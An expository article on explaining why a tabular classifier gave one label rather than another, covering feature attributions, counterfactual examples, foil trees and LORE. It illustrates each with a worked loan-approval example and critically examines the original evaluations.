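# Explaining why a tabular classifier did not give another answer: contrastive rules, relational queries and surrogate models

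## What a "why not" question asks of a tabular classifier

A tabular classifier is a program that reads one row of a table and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Lenders can use one to screen loan applications. Each row describes an applicant, each column holds one fact about that applicant, and the label is "approved" or "refused". Suppose a lender's classifier uses only two columns, yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands. It approves applicants when their income is at least 40 and their debt is at most 15, and it refuses everyone else. It refuses an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, who then asks why the lender did not approve the loan.

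Anyone who can read the approval condition can answer at once, but nobody can read the conditions that most working classifiers apply. A decision tree puts a row through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single columns ("is income at least 40?") and attaches a label to the end of each path, so the lender's condition is a tree with two questions. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or an XGBoost model, combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, and no single path accounts for the result. Many explanation methods therefore treat the classifier as a black box, submitting rows and collecting the outputs without using its inner workings. Often they also train a surrogate, a simpler model (such as a single decision tree) that learns to reproduce the black box's outputs. A global surrogate imitates the black box everywhere, while a local surrogate imitates it only around the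 row in question. The real or generated rows used to train a local surrogate are called its neighbourhood. The explanation then comes from the surrogate, which people can read.

### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, pointed out that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the right answer depends on the "that". In one of his examples, a drought may explain why a famine struck India this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but a failure to build up food reserves might. Lipton proposed that explaining a contrast means citing a cause that made the difference, one with no counterpart on the other side, so causes common to both sides do not explain the contrast even when they are real.

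Miller (2018) brought this idea to AI research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. In Lipton's terms, which Miller kept, the fact is the output the model gave, the foil is the alternative output the user asks about, and a contrastive explanation answers "why the fact rather than the foil?" Miller warns that people often leave the foil unspoken, so the explainer has to guess it. The guess is easy for a loan classifier with two labels, because a refusal has only one foil. If the classifier has a third label, "send to a human underwriter", then "why was I refused?" becomes two questions that may have different answers.

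Even with two labels, a "why not" question can be ambiguous in another way. Miller (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P but Q?" in *Contrastive Explanation*, which also defines the notion formally. The applicant may want to know what would have turned this refusal into an approval, or why a colleague with similar figures was approved. Lipton thought that comparisons with other people usually stand in for a question about oneself. We compare Smith, who fell ill, with Jones, who did not, because we cannot observe a healthy Smith. A classifier allows the direct comparison, because anyone with access can resubmit the applicant's own row with a different income and look at the output.

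### Attributions: a number for each column

The most familiar explanations of tabular classifiers are feature attributions, which score each column's influence on one output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes these methods as splitting a prediction into contributions from the columns without constructing alternative inputs. Other explanation methods are usually compared with two of them, LIME and SHAP.

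*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It generates altered versions of the row, gets the black box's probability for a given label on each, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to these weighted outputs, using a limited number of columns, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. The linear model is a local surrogate, so it only has to match the black box near the row. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is strongly non-linear even there.

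*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides among the columns the gap between the model's average output over the data and its output for this row. Each column's share is the change in expected output from learning its value, averaged over every order of learning the columns. In the loan example, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and debts, independently, from 0 to 30. Half the incomes and half the debts qualify, so the average output is 0.25.

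- Income: learning "35" before the debt moves the expected output from 0.25 to 0; learning it after the debt moves it from 0.5 to 0. The average of −0.25 and −0.5 is −0.375.
- Debt: learning "10" before the income moves the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5; learning it afterwards changes nothing. The average is +0.125.

The two numbers sum to −0.25, which is the drop from the average to this applicant's 0. Their signs are also right, because income counted against the applicant and debt counted in favour. But they don't include a threshold. With debt held at 10, every income below 40 yields the same pair, so applicants with incomes of 39.9 and 21 would receive identical explanations.

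Worse, very different lenders can produce that pair. Suppose another lender accepts debts up to 15 and incomes either below 30 or at least 50. The policy is absurd, but half of all incomes still qualify and an income of 35 still does not, so the two values are again −0.375 and +0.125. Raising the applicant's income to 40 would secure the loan from the original lender but not from this one.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the gap between this output and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each column, each column gets the attribution it would get alone. For moderately rich classes of model, no test that relies only on such attributions can be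 guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a column raises the output. This result concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and it does not hold when the model itself is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in the average case, in experiments on eight standard datasets. LIME belongs to another family, local approximations, whose weakness they regard as well understood. It can mislead when the change that matters lies outside the neighbourhood. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times.

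SHAP is still useful on tables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls tabular models SHAP's strongest fit, because a version for tree ensembles computes the values exactly and in reasonable time. It also cautions that credit columns such as age, tenure and account balance tend to be correlated, and that two accepted ways of averaging over the unknown columns can then give contradictory explanations.

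### Counterfactual examples: an altered row

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving the applicant a counterfactual example, which is an altered row, usually close to the original, that is meant to receive the foil. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They had European data protection law in mind, and they wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or change their circumstances without the company revealing the model's internals.

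To find the altered row x′ for an original row x, with f the model's score and y′ the desired score, they solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the foil, and d penalises distance from the original. In practice they solve for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ to raise the penalty for missing the foil, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all columns, each divided by that column's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the column varies. In the loan data that deviation is 10 for income and 7.5 for debt. The nearest approved row to (35, 10) is (40, 10), at a distance of 5/10, or 0.5.

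The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, and asked what would bring particular students up to the average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, which is beyond any normal grade scale. The weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. For two Black students, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, they stress that a column may still have mattered even if it does not change in a counterfactual example.

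In the loan case, the example (40, 10) leaves debt at 10, so it doesn't show that debt has a limit. An applicant who raises their income to 40 will get the loan if their debt rises to 14, but not if it rises to 16. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals, which helps, but the applicant still has to guess the limits from a few approved points.

Their search is also limited in practice because it follows the slope of the model's score, and a tree ensemble's score is flat except where it jumps. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) gets round this by estimating a slope from many queries in random directions. For one refused application in a German credit dataset, the method found that more money in the applicant's checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants would together have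 brought acceptance. It also found that the application would still have been refused with less credit card debt and no need for a co-applicant.

### Contrastive rules: a region

A contrastive rule is a set of conditions on the columns that describes a region of rows meant to receive the foil. For the loan, the rule is "income at least 40 and debt at most 15". Comparing the applicant's row with this rule shows that income is 5 too low and that debt already qualifies, with room to rise by 5. The rule's coverage, the share of rows to which it applies, is 25%.

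Regions can also be written in other notations. A system named Quest, for example, returns them as a pair of database queries, one for "why" and one for "why not". Two more recent methods, FACET and counterfactual maps, compute regions from the classifier itself rather than from a surrogate.

Attributions can also be contrastive. *Shapley in Context* (2026) notes that one can compute Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, for the difference between two labels' probabilities, and that the result is one label's attribution minus the other's. This can reveal columns that separate the fact from a particular foil when there are several labels, but it adds nothing when there are only two, because the probability of refusal is one minus the probability of approval. The loan applicant's attributions double, to −0.75 for income and +0.25 for debt, and their proportions don't change.

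Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, change the surrogate instead. They observe that the altered rows around an applicant may contain few or no examples of the foil, which leaves a linear fit with little data for learning the contrast. Their method widens the sampling until every label turns up, adds rows of the rarer labels to even out the numbers, and fits a logistic regression, a linear model for telling labels apart. Columns that sharpen the contrast get larger weights. On four medical and scientific tables, with random forests as the black boxes, they repeated each explanation 20 times and found that the five top-ranked columns changed less from run to run than with LIME and two of its variants. Consistent explanations can still be wrong, but the method does address the complaint that LIME explains only one side of the question.

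For a given debt, a linear surrogate's equation yields an income threshold at which the predicted label flips, but the usual bar chart of weights omits it. No linear surrogate can represent the corner in the lender's policy, where more income helps only if debt is at most 15. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about SHAP. On a linear model, a column's attribution is its weight times the value's distance from the column's mean, whatever the other columns hold. Rules add the thresholds, the combinations of conditions and the extent of the region in which they hold.

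*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no method that returns one number per column can both point every applicant towards a useful change and vary smoothly as an applicant's data changes. It gives counterexamples for counterfactual explanations as well as for attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### How a good surrogate gives a bad answer

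Now suppose nobody can see the lender's condition, and someone trains a decision tree on the black box's outputs. The tree recovers the right structure and debt limit but splits income at 38 instead of 40.

Fidelity is the share of rows, in a stated region, on which the surrogate and the black box agree. Some papers report an F1 or R-squared score instead. Here the two models differ only where income lies between 38 and 40 and debt is at most 15. That is 2/40 of the incomes times 15/30 of the debts, or 2.5% of all rows, so fidelity over the whole table is 97.5%. But fidelity depends on the region. The surrogate approves 27.5% of rows, including all of the 25% that the black box approves, so fidelity among the rows the surrogate approves is about 91%. Among rows within 5 of the applicant on both columns, it is 80%.

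A proposed counterfactual example is valid if the black box, and not only the surrogate, gives it the foil. The nearest row that the surrogate classifies as approved is (38, 10), but the black box classifies it as refused. An applicant who follows this advice and raises their income by 3 thousand will be refused again.

The failure occurs because the search looks for the closest row that the surrogate approves, and that row lies on the surrogate's own boundary. The two models disagree on the rows between this boundary and the black box's. If the surrogate's boundary is nearer to the applicant, the search stops at one of these rows, however narrow the gap between the boundaries. Better overall fidelity does not fix this, as a comparison of three possible surrogates shows.

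| Surrogate's income split | Fidelity, all rows | Fidelity, rows it approves | Nearest counterfactual example | Black box's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 97.5% | 90.9% | (38, 10) | refused |
| 39.9 | 99.9% | 99.5% | (39.9, 10) | refused |
| 42 | 97.5% | 100% | (42, 10) | approved |

The split at 39.9 is almost perfect, but its advice still fails. The split at 42 has the same overall accuracy as the split at 38, yet its advice works, although it requires 2 thousand more than necessary. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds linear surrogates that account for this trade-off. It uses "coverage" in a narrower sense, to mean the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate also approves. The split at 38 covers all of these approvals, while the more cautious split at 42 covers 90% and gives up the rest to make its advice valid.

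Real surrogates also tend to be less faithful close to the explained row than far from it. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured LIME's fidelity inside spheres of different sizes around the row. On an artificial dataset, fidelity was markedly worse in the small spheres because the linear fit followed the overall shape of the black box's boundary and missed the nearby part. On a credit dataset, LIME's average fidelity close to the row was 0.67, and narrowing its weighting raised that only to 0.70. Laugel and colleagues' own surrogate, trained on rows around the nearest point of the boundary, reached 0.85.

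Evidence from complete classifiers supports this. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing only the final stage of a classifier moved its boundary and changed how easy it was to find counterfactuals, but left predictive performance much the same. Two models with similar performance can therefore lead to different advice for applicants. By 2019, experts in finance, healthcare and other industries had told Dhurandhar and colleagues that their companies were moving away from stand-in models such as LIME, which did not meet their regulatory standards.

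One remedy is to search for counterfactuals on the black box directly. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) observes that a valid counterfactual found this way agrees with the black box by construction, but argues that it can still misrepresent what the model has learned about the data. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to keep the surrogate and check its proposals against the black box. A single row takes one query, and submitting (38, 10) returns a refusal. A rule is harder to check, because "income at least 38 and debt at most 15" covers far more rows than anyone can submit. A test of 100 random rows from that region would find about nine refusals, all with incomes between 38 and 40, which is where an applicant who did just enough to satisfy the rule would land.

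## Foil trees: subtracting one decision path from another

A decision tree's output can always be explained by listing the conditions that the row met on its way to a leaf (the end of a path, where the label sits). But the list can be long, and much of it may have no bearing on the foil. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to shorten it. The method finds the path the row followed and a path that leads to the foil, then reports only the conditions on the second path that are missing from the first. This short workshop paper describes the work as preliminary.

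They had considered a simpler method, which was to rank the columns by importance for the fact, rank them again for the foil, and compare the two lists. But a column can hold the same rank in both lists even though the model uses it differently for each label. For example, income could come first for both approvals and refusals, and the comparison would then show no difference for income. Conditions such as "income at least 40" avoid this problem because they include the direction and the threshold.

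### The eight steps on a small tree

Suppose a lender's black-box classifier assigns one of three labels, "approved", "refused" or "send to a human underwriter", based on income and debt, both in thousands, and years in the current job. An applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 10 and four years in the job.

The first step retrieves the fact, which is "refused". The second fixes the foil, and here the applicant has named it: "approved". The third collects local rows, either from an existing dataset or by generating them, and gets the black box's label for each one. (The way a method generates these rows can change the answer, a problem that LORE, another method from 2018, tackles directly.) The fourth step trains a decision tree on these rows, giving more weight to those that resemble the applicant's, as LIME does. The tree only has to tell the foil from everything else, so "refused" and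 "send to a human underwriter" merge into "not approved". Say that training produces these five questions:

1. Is debt at most 15? If not, the label is "not approved". If so, go to question 2.
2. Is income at least 60? If so, "approved". If not, go to question 3.
3. Is income at least 38? If not, "not approved". If so, go to question 4.
4. Has the applicant spent at least three years in the job? If not, "not approved". If so, go to question 5.
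5. Is income at least 40? If so, "approved". If not, "not approved".

The fifth step finds the fact leaf, where the applicant's row ends up after passing question 1 and failing questions 2 and 3. The sixth step picks the foil leaf with the fewest questions between it and the fact leaf. This tree has two foil leaves, one after question 2 and one after question 5. The path from the fact leaf to the first goes through two questions (3 and 2), and the path to the second goes through three (3, 4 and 5), so the method picks the leaf after question 2.

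The seventh step is the subtraction. Write F for the set of conditions on the path to the fact leaf and G for the set on the path to the foil leaf:

F = {debt ≤ 15, income < 60, income < 38}

G = {debt ≤ 15, income ≥ 60}

G \ F = {income ≥ 60}

The last line contains the conditions in G that are not in F. Both paths pass through question 2 but leave it by different branches, so G's condition from that question remains. The method merges remaining conditions that concern the same column. For example, if it had picked the leaf after question 5, the remaining conditions would have been income ≥ 38, at least three years in the job and income ≥ 40, and it would have merged the two income conditions into income ≥ 40.

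The eighth step puts the result into words: for an approval, income should be at least 60.

### The conditions that drop out

That answer doesn't mention debt, but the foil leaf also requires a debt of at most 15. A row reaches the leaf only if it meets every condition in G, including those that G shares with F. The applicant's row already meets the shared conditions because they lie on its own path, so raising only the income to 60 leads to "approved" in the tree. The higher income would not be enough if the applicant's debt rose to 16. Another applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 25 who read the answer as a general rule would wrongly expect approval.

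The conditions that subtraction removes can depend on which column the tree happened to split on first in training. For the applicant refused by the simpler, two-column lender in the previous section, a tree that splits on income first reaches a refusal at that split. The refusal and approval paths then share no conditions, and the answer is "income at least 40 and debt at most 15". A tree that splits on debt first has "debt at most 15" on both paths, so the answer is only "income at least 40". Both trees agree with the lender on every possible row, so perfect fidelity does not determine whether the answer includes debt.

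So the subtracted answer is a comparison with one particular row, and it is a safe contrastive rule for other rows only if nothing was subtracted. The full set G describes the region. An explainer could remove most of the danger by printing the shared conditions as a short proviso ("as long as your debt stays at or below 15").

### Choosing the foil and the leaf

In the example, the applicant named the foil. When nobody does, the method uses the second most likely class, as van der Waa and colleagues did throughout their tests. If the black box gives "refused" a probability of 0.55, "send to a human underwriter" 0.30 and "approved" 0.15, this default explains why the application did not go to an underwriter, which is probably not what the applicant wanted to know. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest either asking the user or learning from feedback which foil people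 mean, but they leave both for future work. The accompanying software, Robeer's *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (2018), has the same default but lets the user name a foil.

I think the choice of leaf would matter more if this explanation were used as advice, because the applicant would have to do much more to reach one leaf than the other.

The applicant would need 25 thousand more in income to reach the nearest leaf in the tree, but only 5 thousand more to reach the leaf after question 5, since they already have the three years in the job. The method still selects the nearest leaf because it counts questions and ignores how much the applicant's values would have to change.

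Van der Waa and colleagues raise a different concern, that the nearest leaf may hold only a few rows or label many of them wrongly. They propose treating the tree as a graph with weighted steps and searching for the path to a foil leaf that has the lowest total weight. In their own tests, they gave every step a weight of one. Giving lower weights to steps towards accurate leaves would favour longer but more reliable answers. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses a measure that would suit this purpose. It is the fidelity at a single leaf, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output as that leaf.

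Robeer's software can pick the closest leaf, the leaf with the most foil rows, the purest leaf, or a random one. None of these strategies measures how much the applicant would have to change. *Tribe or Not?* (2023) applies the same method to tweets that a classifier labels Red or Blue. It picks the foil leaf and subtracts the paths as before, then adds a real tweet from the foil leaves that the classifier labelled correctly and whose column values are close to the original's. A loan applicant would see a real approved case next to the rule, but a poor choice of leaf would still produce a poor rule.

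The method also treats "why A and not B?" and "why B and not A?" as separate questions, using a tree that recognises B for the first and one that recognises A for the second. Even if the two trees had the same structure, the subtraction would run the other way. For example, at question 5 the five-question tree approves an applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 10 and four years in the job. The nearest "not approved" leaf is on the other branch of that question, so the answer to "why was I approved?" is that income is not below 40. The refused applicant was given a threshold of 60. Both answers come from the same tree, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of what the lender requires.

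### The 2018 tests

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, covering iris species, diabetes and heart disease. On each dataset they trained a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network as the black boxes. The ranges below cover all four models.

| Dataset | Rows | Features, as reported | Black box's own F1 | Mean conditions per answer | Fidelity (F1) |
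|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.93–0.97 | 1.32–1.94 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Diabetes | 769 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.66 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 | 0.94–1.00 | 1.19–1.56 | 0.86–0.99 |

Across all twelve combinations, answers averaged 1.33 conditions and fidelity averaged 0.93. Fidelity here is an F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's foil labels that match the black box's with the share of the black box's foil rows that the tree also labels as the foil. The average time per explanation was at most about a tenth of a second.

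The answers are short partly because the method drops shared conditions and partly because it prefers the nearest leaf, so their length is weak evidence that people would understand them better. For three of the four diabetes models, the mean length was 0.98 conditions, so at least about 2% of the answers must have been empty. Van der Waa and colleagues report that the method found no difference between fact and foil in these cases, but they don't trace the cause. One possible cause is that the sampled local rows all receive the fact, which leaves the tree with no foil leaf to compare with.

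Seven of the twelve black boxes have a reported F1 of 1.00, including all four on diabetes, which weakens the evidence in two ways. First, the paper also reports the trees' accuracy against the true labels, with a mean of 0.92, as a sign that the explanations generalise. But a black box with a perfect score reproduces the true labels, so accuracy becomes the same measurement as fidelity, and the two figures are identical in all seven cases. Second, the four kinds of model were meant to show that the method works with any black box. If they all give the same labels, they hardly differ as tests, and three of the diabetes models have identical scores for length, accuracy and fidelity.

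Perfect scores on a medical task are suspicious. The paper counts nine features in the diabetes data, but the public dataset has eight measurements per patient and a ninth column with the diagnosis. If the diagnosis was included among the inputs, one would expect black boxes with perfect scores and answers of about one condition. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it was.

Each tree is a local surrogate, but its fidelity is measured on the test set, which includes rows far from the one it explains. The mean of 0.93 therefore doesn't show how well the trees matched the black box near the explained rows, where Laugel and colleagues found LIME to be weakest. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found the same pattern with logistic regressions fitted around 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities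 was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.1094 close to the points. Those surrogates were not trees, and points near the boundary are a hard case, so the numbers don't apply to foil trees.

Nor did the tests measure validity, since nobody changed a row as the answer suggested and submitted it to the black box.

No users took part in the workshop study either. Robeer's master's thesis, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018), did include an experiment with 121 participants, who preferred contrastive explanations to non-contrastive ones, found them easier to understand and more informative, and were more willing to act on the decision. Preferring an explanation and being willing to act on a decision do not show that a person understands it, and persuading people is risky when the explanation may be wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) later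 compared rule-based and example-based explanations in tests with users.

### An answer that points the wrong way

The one complete explanation printed in the paper appears to be backwards. The black box labels a flower Setosa, and the user asks why it is not Versicolor. The printed answer is that a Versicolor should have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm.

The dataset has 50 flowers of each species. The widest Setosa petal measures 0.6 cm and the narrowest Versicolor petal 1.0 cm, so every Setosa meets the petal condition and no Versicolor does. About 30 flowers meet both conditions, all of them Setosa. The reversed conditions, a petal width above 0.8 cm and a sepal width of at most 3.3 cm, fit 49 of the 50 Versicolor flowers. The most likely explanation is that the conditions of the fact leaf ended up in a sentence about the foil, though a misprint would produce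 the same text.

Even the corrected rule would also fit 45 of the 50 flowers of the third species, Virginica. The subtraction must have removed whatever conditions kept Virginica out of the foil leaf, unless the weighting gave those flowers too little influence to matter.

The example in Robeer's software has the direction right. It gives a sepal length of at most 6.517 cm and a petal width of at most 0.868 cm as the reasons why a flower is Setosa and not Versicolor. Robeer adds that the black box would have switched to Versicolor if both values had been above their thresholds and everything else had stayed the same, but the example does not include a test of this. Such a flower would be unusual because it would still have the short petals of a Setosa. Of the 30 flowers in the dataset that exceed both thresholds, 22 are Virginica and 8 are Versicolor.

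### The software today

Nobody actively maintains the original package any more, according to a warning in its documentation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the warning and dates the package's last change to January 2023. The warning refers users to a new implementation in Explabox, a toolkit that includes foil trees among several explanation methods. *Explabox* (Robeer, Bron and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit as built for auditing machine learning models at the Netherlands National Police. However, the toolkit's documentation states that it currently supports only natural language text. Anyone who wants foil trees for tabular data has to run the old package or reimplement the eight steps, which is not a large job with a standard decision-tree library.

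## LORE: how the sampled neighbourhood shapes the answer

A foil tree learns only from the local rows it receives, and van der Waa and colleagues left open where those rows should come from. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) makes that choice central to its method, LORE (local rule-based explanations). LORE generates rows similar to the explained row, aiming for half with the same label and half with the other, and trains a decision tree on them. The tree gives a factual rule, which states conditions for the fact, and one or more contrastive rules. The 2018 version handles only two labels.

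### Generating the rows

LORE uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates in each generation and varies them to produce the next. It begins with copies of the applicant's row. In each of ten generations it keeps the fittest rows, swaps column values between some pairs, and replaces some values with random draws from the same column's distribution. Two separate runs, each with its own fitness function, together produce 1,000 rows. For an original row x, a generated row z, a black box b and a distance d between 0 and 1, the functions are:

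same-label fitness(z) = [b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

other-label fitness(z) = [b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the right label, the second rewards closeness, and the third penalises exact copies of x.

The two-column lender from earlier approves incomes of at least 40 with debts of at most 15, so it refuses the applicant at (35, 10). LORE's distance combines a normalised Euclidean distance for numbers with a count of mismatched categories. To simplify the arithmetic, this example instead uses d, the average change over the two columns, with each change divided by its column's range (40 for income, 30 for debt).

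| Generated row | Black box's output | Same-label fitness | Other-label fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (35, 10) | refused | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (36, 10) | refused | 1.988 | 0.988 |
| (39, 10) | refused | 1.950 | 0.950 |
| (40, 10) | approved | 0.938 | 1.938 |
| (50, 10) | approved | 0.813 | 1.813 |

The other-label run favours approved rows just across the boundary, where data is needed for a contrast. But the same-label run favours refused rows close to the applicant, scoring an income of 39 below one of 36, so it can leave a gap on the refused side of the boundary. If the refused rows reach only 37 and the approved rows start at 40, a tree that splits halfway between them puts the threshold at 38.5. This tree matches the black box on every generated row, but its nearest counterfactual example is invalid, as with the earlier surrogate that split at 38. Random replacements fill some of the gap,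 but the fitness functions don't require this.

### Reading rules off the tree

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, whose loan application the black box refuses. The applicant's path through the tree gives the factual rule that a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less is refused. Four other paths lead to approval, and LORE counts how many conditions on each path the applicant fails to meet.

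| Path to approval | Conditions broken |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 (income) |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, job "other" | 1 (job) |
| Age above 25, job "other", income at most 1,500 | 2 (age, job) |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 (age, income) |

LORE returns every path with the lowest count, which here means the first two. (The paper labels both "deny", an obvious misprint for "grant".) It can also turn each rule into a counterfactual example by changing the values that violate the rule just enough to satisfy it, such as setting income slightly above 900.

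LORE avoids two of the foil tree's problems. It returns whole paths, so the answer includes conditions that the applicant already meets, and it combines the conditions on each column into a single range. On the five-question tree in the previous section, the applicant would therefore fail one condition for the leaf that requires an income of 60 and one for the leaf that requires 40, and would see both leaves. But LORE still ignores the size of a change, so a new job counts the same as a slightly higher income.

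### The 2018 evaluation

The tests used census data on incomes, recidivism data from the COMPAS risk-scoring system and German credit data. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's neighbourhood with four simpler ones, and three of the five neighbourhoods show the pattern.

| Neighbourhood | Fidelity on the tree's training rows (F1) | Fidelity under the factual rule (F1) | Fidelity under the contrastive rules (F1) | Validity of counterfactual examples |
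|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic rows | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.756 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest test rows | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.583 | 0.349 |
| Nearest rows plus random rows | 0.904 | 0.920 | 0.712 | 0.494 |

The genetic rows do better on every measure here, but the last column matters most to an applicant. The black box did not assign the foil to about 41% of the altered rows built from LORE's rules. The tree's fidelity was nearly perfect because it was tested on the rows it had learned from, whereas a counterfactual example sits right at a threshold, where those rows may be sparse. The gap described above would produce this combination of scores, although the paper does not investigate the cause.

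Guidotti and colleagues also ran LORE ten times on the same row and compared the columns in the factual rules, using the Jaccard coefficient (the number of columns that two rules share, divided by the number that appear in either). On the German credit data, LORE averaged 0.69 with a neural network and 0.82 with a support vector machine. Anchors, a rule method from the inventors of LIME, scored 0.53 and 0.32. The coefficient ignores thresholds, so two rules that differ only in putting the income limit at 38 or 45 would count as identical. The test also left out the contrastive rules.

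*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) reports that LORE's code occasionally returns no rule. The code also gives each category its own column and treats that column as an ordinary number, so a rule can require a person to have two jobs at once. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) says that LORE's rules tend to be overcomplicated and inconsistent with SHAP values, and attributes this to the greedy way decision trees choose their splits. The overcomplication is the more serious problem, since rules and SHAP values explain different things and need not agree.

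### Five neighbourhoods instead of one

*Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2022) introduces a revised method, LOREsa. It generates five neighbourhoods, trains a tree on each and merges the trees into one, to reduce the effect of chance in sampling any one neighbourhood. LOREsa also handles more than two labels. Users can list columns that must not change, or may change in only one direction, and LOREsa discards contrastive rules that violate these limits. It also checks each counterfactual example against the black box and withholds any that do not receive the foil, but the contrastive rule around a valid example still comes from the tree.

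On average across ten tabular datasets and other tests, the largest difference between five explanations of the same row fell from 0.259 with LORE to 0.107 with LOREsa. The factual rules shortened from 4.9 conditions to 4.0 and covered 74% of the neighbourhood instead of 49%. But their precision, the share of covered rows to which the black box gives the fact, fell from 0.993 to 0.772. An appendix reports a precision of at least 0.96 on the census, COMPAS and German credit data, so if both tables are right, the loss must be mostly in the other datasets. The average explanation took 316 seconds.

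Limiting which columns can change also has a drawback. For a 20-year-old African American man whom a neural network rated at high risk of reoffending, the unrestricted rules included changes of age, sex and race. With those columns fixed, the remaining rules required fewer prior arrests or a longer time between screening and arrest. On the census data, the average number of conditions to change rose from 1.3 to 2.2 when age, sex, race, native country and marital status were fixed.

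Merging makes repeated runs agree more closely, but the answer they agree on can still depend on how the method samples. Guidotti and co-authors tested this by replacing the genetic search with random generation. For deep neural networks, the average factual rule shrank from 7 conditions to 3.5, and its coverage rose from 55% to 83%. Fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.85, which favours the genetic search, but the two figures were measured on different neighbourhoods. Coverage also depended on the distance function. For the same networks, rules covered 55% of the neighbourhood with normalised Euclidean distance and 21% with a distance based on mean deviations. Fidelity was 0.99 in both cases, so it gave no basis for choosing between the two neighbourhoods.

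The algorithm replaces values one column at a time, so it can generate unrealistic rows, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Guidotti and co-authors acknowledge that it may ignore such correlations between columns. The finished counterfactual examples were closer to real data than those from two other methods. Their mean distance from the nearest real row was 0.026, against 0.067 for a brute-force search and 0.166 for an optimisation method. This comparison excludes the thousands of intermediate rows that determined the tree's thresholds.

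### Unjustified counterfactuals

A counterfactual example can be valid and still have no support in the training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) observes that classifiers sometimes assign a label in isolated pockets that contain no training rows with that label. A random forest, for example, might approve applicants in a small, isolated range of incomes and debts because a few of its trees happen to overlap there. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual example justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training row with the same label without crossing the black box's decision boundary, and unjustified otherwise. They give the example of a physician, for whom an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous.

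The search for pockets starts with a ball around the explained row, extending to the nearest correctly classified training row with the other label. It fills the ball with random rows, keeps those that receive the other label, and links any two that lie within a small distance of each other. A chain of links approximates the continuous path. If a group of linked rows does not connect to a training row, the search widens until the group connects to one or stops growing.

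Pockets were common. With a random forest of 200 trees, 81% of the test rows in a recidivism dataset had at least one unjustified row nearby, and on average 26.6% of the nearby other-label rows were unjustified. For the Boston housing data, the figures were 63% and 16.0%. With a support vector machine, the share of Boston test rows that had an unjustified row nearby fell to 29%.

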